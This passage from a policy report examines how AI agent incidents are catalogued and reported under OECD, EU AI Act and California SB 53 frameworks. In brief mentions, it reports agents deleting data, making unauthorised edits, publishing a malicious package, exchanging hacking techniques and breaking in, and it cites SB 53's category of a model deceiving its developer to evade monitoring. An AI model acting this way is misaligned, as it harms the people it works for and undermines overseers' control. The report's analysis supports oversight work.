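A catalogue that contains only agent incidents can't show how they differ from incidents involving other software. To find out whether agents' mistakes go unnoticed for longer than those of ordinary software, a researcher needs to know when both kinds of mistake were made and noticed. Wang and colleagues included low-autonomy systems for this reason.

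For events that caused or nearly caused harm, adding fields to the AIID therefore seems the better choice. It already has editors who return to old records, stores the full text of its sources and lets anyone download the data. The AIID could hide the new fields until an editor applies the agent tag, which happened about three times a week between August and late November. The AIR and METR catalogues could continue separately for flaws and tests, and give the AIID number for any event that the AIID also records.

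AIR's experience also suggests which fields to add first. Its team assigned an autonomy level to every record in the main population, so that field is practical, especially with Wang and colleagues' two levels as a fallback. The outcome of safeguards is known for only a fifth of records, which is too few for statistics but enough to help someone looking for a precedent. A field for tool access should wait until someone has shown that editors can fill it in.

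Nobody has tested how often public sources contain enough information to date an incident's detection, but internal sources often do. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 failures of systems that combine AI models with tools and other components. They drew 97 from public post-mortems and issue trackers and 53 from anonymised company reports. For each failure, they recorded how people detected it and how long that took. Crashes took an average of 12 minutes to detect, while failures in which the system kept running but produced wrong results took 4.2 days.

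Those averages probably understate the delay for agents in general. Paul and Nandy accepted only failures with a documented root cause, and engineers can't document the cause of a failure they haven't noticed. The companies' reports also came from only a few organisations. Even so, the averages show a contrast between 12 minutes and 4.2 days that the public databases can't show.

Creating a new catalogue or adding a field does not give editors access to such reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that databases built on voluntary reporting usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. A coalition of over 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is drafting a scheme that would require members to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). If those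 records include the time of discovery and the agent's permissions, and outside editors can read them, the editors could fill in many of AIR's unknowns.

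## Official reporting forms that ask for detection dates and causes

Government bodies and researchers have drafted forms with several fields that the public databases lack. A company filling in such a form could often use its own logs to answer questions that an outside editor has to mark "unknown".

### The OECD's 29 criteria

For the OECD's common reporting framework, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AIID, the OECD's incident monitor (AIM), its product recall portal and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources, then added 19 to fill gaps, such as details about the submitter and the amount of harm.

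Four of the resulting 29 criteria bear most directly on agents:

| Criterion | Answer format | Mandatory? | Does AIM fill it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. How the AI system is related to the incident | One or more of six links, or "other", with an explanation | Yes | No field, though the reason for a label sometimes covers it |
| 5. Date of first known occurrence | A date | No | One date, which tends to follow the news |
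| 24. Whether the incident is linked to the interaction of multiple AI systems | A checkbox and a short explanation | No | No |
| 26. Maximum autonomy level | One of four levels, or "other" | No | Only in some records |

Criterion 3 lists three direct links between an AI system and an incident. The system is a "direct cause" if its malfunction or wrong output is the primary reason for the incident, and a "contributing factor" if it played a secondary role. The third direct link, "failure to act", covers a system that missed something it should have caught. The indirect links are human error, failure to comply with the law, and "overreliance and intentional misuse".

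The wholesaler could tick "direct cause", because its agent entered the wrong discounts, and also "human error", which includes incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring by an operator. Ticking both would record the firm's part as well as the agent's. The last link is less useful for agents, because an employee who trusts an agent too much and a criminal who uses one to attack someone would get the same label. An analyst would have to read the explanations to tell them apart.

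The framework has no field for the date of detection. A national authority could easily add one, since Perset and colleagues expect other bodies to adapt the list and make more criteria mandatory. They also suggest asking people with privileged access for more detail about causes.

### The EU's forms

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (roughly what the AIID calls developers) to report such incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred.

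The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a causal role, and in any case within these limits:

| Type of incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The deadline is counted from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer learns of the incident. If the wholesaler's case counted as serious, the report would be due by 29 April, 15 days after the supplier's complaint and 57 days after the first wrong discount. The deadline would be no earlier if the company had monitored its agent badly, and there would be no deadline if it never noticed the problem.

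Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations set targets for their average time to detection, with tighter targets for riskier systems. Missing a target would have consequences, such as an external audit. Organisations could meet these targets by reporting only the incidents they had found quickly, so an auditor would need to look for incidents the organisation had missed.

The European Commission published a draft form for these reports in September 2025 and asked for comments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Web searches turned up no final version. The draft, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for:

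- the start and end of the incident
- the date and time of its detection
- the date on which the manufacturer realised that it had to report the incident
- the date of the report itself

With these dates, an analyst could separate slow detection from slow reporting, which a single incident date can't do. But the form has no field for when the company told the people affected, so it still wouldn't show how long the Philadelphia police were left uninformed. The detection field also takes a year, month and day but no hour, despite its name, so the recorded delay in the PocketOS case, where the owner noticed within 10 minutes, would be zero days.

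The dates also need definitions, because two careful people could otherwise fill in the form with very different ones. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an "end date" could be when someone fixed the system or when the harm stopped. Similarly, the detection date for the malicious package on PyPI could be when the registry removed it or when Anthropic later discovered that its model had published it.

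Providers report causes in stages on the draft form. In the first report, they describe what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality". They can then send follow-up reports with preliminary findings, and they give their conclusions about root causes in the final report. All of these answers are open text.

The form has no field for autonomy. The closest field is "operator of system at the time of the incident", which offers only "professional user" and "other". The omission is surprising because the European Commission (2025) aims, in the accompanying draft guidance, to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

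A separate template covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and based its fields on Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can sign this code to help show that they comply with the Act. Under Commitment 9, signatories must track, document and correct serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

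The code's third draft, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes, nearly describes a field for the causal chain. Companies would report the "chain of events" behind a serious incident, including indirect causes, as far as they could reconstruct it. They would also provide a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. For an agent, the chain matters more than any single output, because the harm often comes from a series of individually reasonable steps. But the draft didn't explain how to do the analysis or what evidence to base it on.

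### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons, which include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amended dates appear in Holistic AI's *Article 113*:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
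| Article 73, under the Act's general starting date | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and main requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and main requirements for AI in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 therefore formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. Its reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until December 2027, although a regulator or court could interpret the law differently. For now, the EU reporting duty that has practical effect is the one on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

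Even after 2027, the Act would probably not cover the wholesaler's agent, because keeping supplier records isn't among the listed high-risk uses. Most coding agents would fall outside it for the same reason.

When the high-risk rules do apply, who receives an incident report will depend on who built the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will supervise most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and will receive their incident reports. If Anthropic built a high-risk agent on Claude, it would report incidents to the AI Office, while another company that built one on Claude would generally report to a national authority. Anyone looking for patterns across Claude-based agents would need both sets of reports. The Commission should be able to combine them, because Article 73 requires national authorities to notify it of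 every serious incident.

### California's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
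2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

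The fourth situation is the most interesting for agents because the developer has to report it even if nobody was harmed. The EU's definition has no equivalent. California's definition is otherwise narrower, since it doesn't cover ordinary property damage. The Replit and PocketOS deletions wouldn't qualify, and neither would the false police tip.

Neither law creates a public database of individual reports. Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities and the Commission, and the article doesn't require anyone to publish them. SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027. So the AIID and AIAAIC will still depend on journalists and voluntary disclosures, even for incidents that a company has described in detail to a regulator.

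### What an investigator needs from an agent's operator

A field for causes is only useful if somebody has the evidence to fill it in. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan set out which evidence that is. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the decisions of the organisation. For agents, they distinguish three kinds of cause:

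- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include its training data, how it learned from that data, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information to the model and carries out its actions.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use: the task, the tools the agent has and the information it works with.
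- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The category describes an agent's observable behaviour and doesn't assume that it thinks like a person.

These combine into a chain, in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error and the error leads to harm. Each kind of cause calls for somewhat different evidence:

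| Kind of cause | Evidence specific to it | Evidence useful for all three |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, records of updates | The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and timestamps |
| Contextual factors | User's instructions, outside information the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | The same |
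| Cognitive errors | None | The same |

Without logs of the model's reasoning and actions, an investigator has almost no evidence for diagnosing a cognitive error. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the model's actions, so investigators may also need to rerun the agent under the original conditions.

The wholesaler's case shows how much depends on this evidence. Suppose the new invoice layout put an early-payment discount in the column that used to hold each supplier's agreed discount. The wholesaler paid too late to qualify, but the agent applied the discount anyway. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true:

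| Possible finding | Kind of cause | Would a news report reveal it? | Who could establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers changed their invoice layout | Contextual | Probably, if a supplier talked to the journalist | The wholesaler or a supplier |
| The agent could edit accounts without approval | Contextual | Perhaps | The wholesaler, from its settings |
| The accounting software accepted discounts of any size | Contextual | Unlikely | The wholesaler or the software's maker |
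| The scaffolding dropped the column headings before the model saw the invoice | System | No | The agent's vendor, from scaffolding logs |
| The model received the headings but overlooked them | Cognitive: observation | No | Whoever holds the model's inputs and reasoning |
| The model read "early payment" but assumed the discount always applied | Cognitive: understanding | No | Whoever holds the model's inputs and reasoning |

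For any of the last three explanations, a trade magazine would report only that the agent had misread the invoices. But the remedies differ. If the scaffolding dropped the headings, a better model wouldn't have helped. If the model misunderstood the term, the vendor could add an instruction about early-payment discounts. A limit on discounts would reduce the damage in all three cases, though it might not catch errors this small.

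The table also shows that "the operator" may be several companies, so a form that only one of them fills in will have gaps. The wholesaler knows what the agent could do, the vendor has the scaffolding, and the developer of the underlying model knows how its training changed.

Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that companies put the less sensitive evidence in the incident report, including redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and what each tool allowed the agent to do. Companies would keep the complete logs and records of updates, and give them to investigators on request.

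But the evidence may not last long enough. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If the only logs of the wholesaler's agent followed the 30-day rule, those available on 14 April would go back only to about 15 March, so the first 12 days would be missing, including the first misread invoice.

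Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through users' accounts. This is probably the easiest way to improve later reports on incidents that develop slowly, although it means storing more personal and confidential data.

### Serious incidents only, or near misses too?

Proposals differ on which events companies should have to report. Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents* (2025), a CSET policy brief, is part of a plan that combines mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies would have to report every incident, however minor, as well as near misses. Each report would give the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context.

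The argument for this breadth is that regulators could see dangers before they cause serious harm and notice small harms that add up. Both reasons apply to agents. The wholesaler's individual errors were trivial, and even its total loss of $9,000 would probably not count as serious harm under the AI Act. If 500 firms used the same agent and each lost $9,000, the total would be $4.5 million, but no firm would have a serious incident to report.

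The EU's narrower approach takes less work to run. Sidhu and colleagues note that a broader duty could overburden companies and authorities, especially if people have to review each report by hand. That worry is realistic for agents, since AI companies were reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes in autumn 2026. Spending half an hour on each of 20,000 reports would take officials 10,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for six people, and they could easily overlook the few reports that mattered.

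A sensible compromise would be to require full reports on serious incidents and periodic summaries of everything else. A vendor could report, for example, that its agents had made 300 unauthorised edits in two million tasks, grouped by cause. Regulators would then have the total number of tasks, which incident databases lack, and could ask for details if incidents with one cause increased quickly. Because the summaries would depend on the vendor's own searches for incidents, regulators would need to check a sample.

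### Causes at once, or in a later report?

The Commission's draft form requires little information about causes at first, while the OECD and CSET want detailed categories from the start. Anthropic's changing account of its break-ins supports the Commission's approach, because a form that required a definite cause within 15 days would have recorded the misconfigured tests but not the problems with the models' reasoning.

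It also makes sense to ask about causes early, because memories fade and companies delete logs. A reporter who has to consider several kinds of cause may save evidence that would otherwise be lost. Sidhu and colleagues add that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. For example, a provider could answer the Commission's question about likely causality with only "model error".

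The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose combines the two approaches. Reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the receiving body links the reports with a shared ID. In the initial report, they describe what the system did without explaining why. They then give *suspected* causes in open text and tick any that apply from a list including data, the model, user behaviour and gaps in governance. "Unknown" is also an option.

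Keeping behaviour apart from explanation would have helped with PocketOS, where AIM's summary mixes what the agent did with a guess about why.

The template also handles dates better than the other forms:

| Fact | OECD framework | Commission's draft high-risk form | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Optional | Yes | Required: known, estimated or unknown |
| Detection date | No | Yes | Required: known, estimated or unknown |
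| Causes | Required, from a list | Likely cause first, root causes later | Suspected causes required, as text and from a list |
| Autonomy | Optional, maximum level | No | Optional, open text |
| Interacting systems | Optional checkbox | No | Optional, with a separate entry for each implicated system |

The separate entries would suit the Hugging Face break-in, in which several agents exchanged hacking techniques. Reporters can also mark one system as the main contributor, which the OECD's checkbox doesn't allow.

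The template's weakest part for agent incidents is how it records autonomy. Reporters can mention autonomy when they describe how the organisation had set up the system, but they don't have to, and analysts would struggle to compare the answers. The list of intended uses has options such as facial recognition and hiring but none for an agent that does general office work. The OECD's four levels of autonomy would be easy to add, provided that reporters applied them to the harmful action.

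The template defines the end date as when the system returned to normal functioning, so it also needs a separate date for when the harm was remedied. If the wholesaler corrected its agent on 15 April but didn't refund its suppliers until June, the incident would appear to have ended while the suppliers were still owed money.
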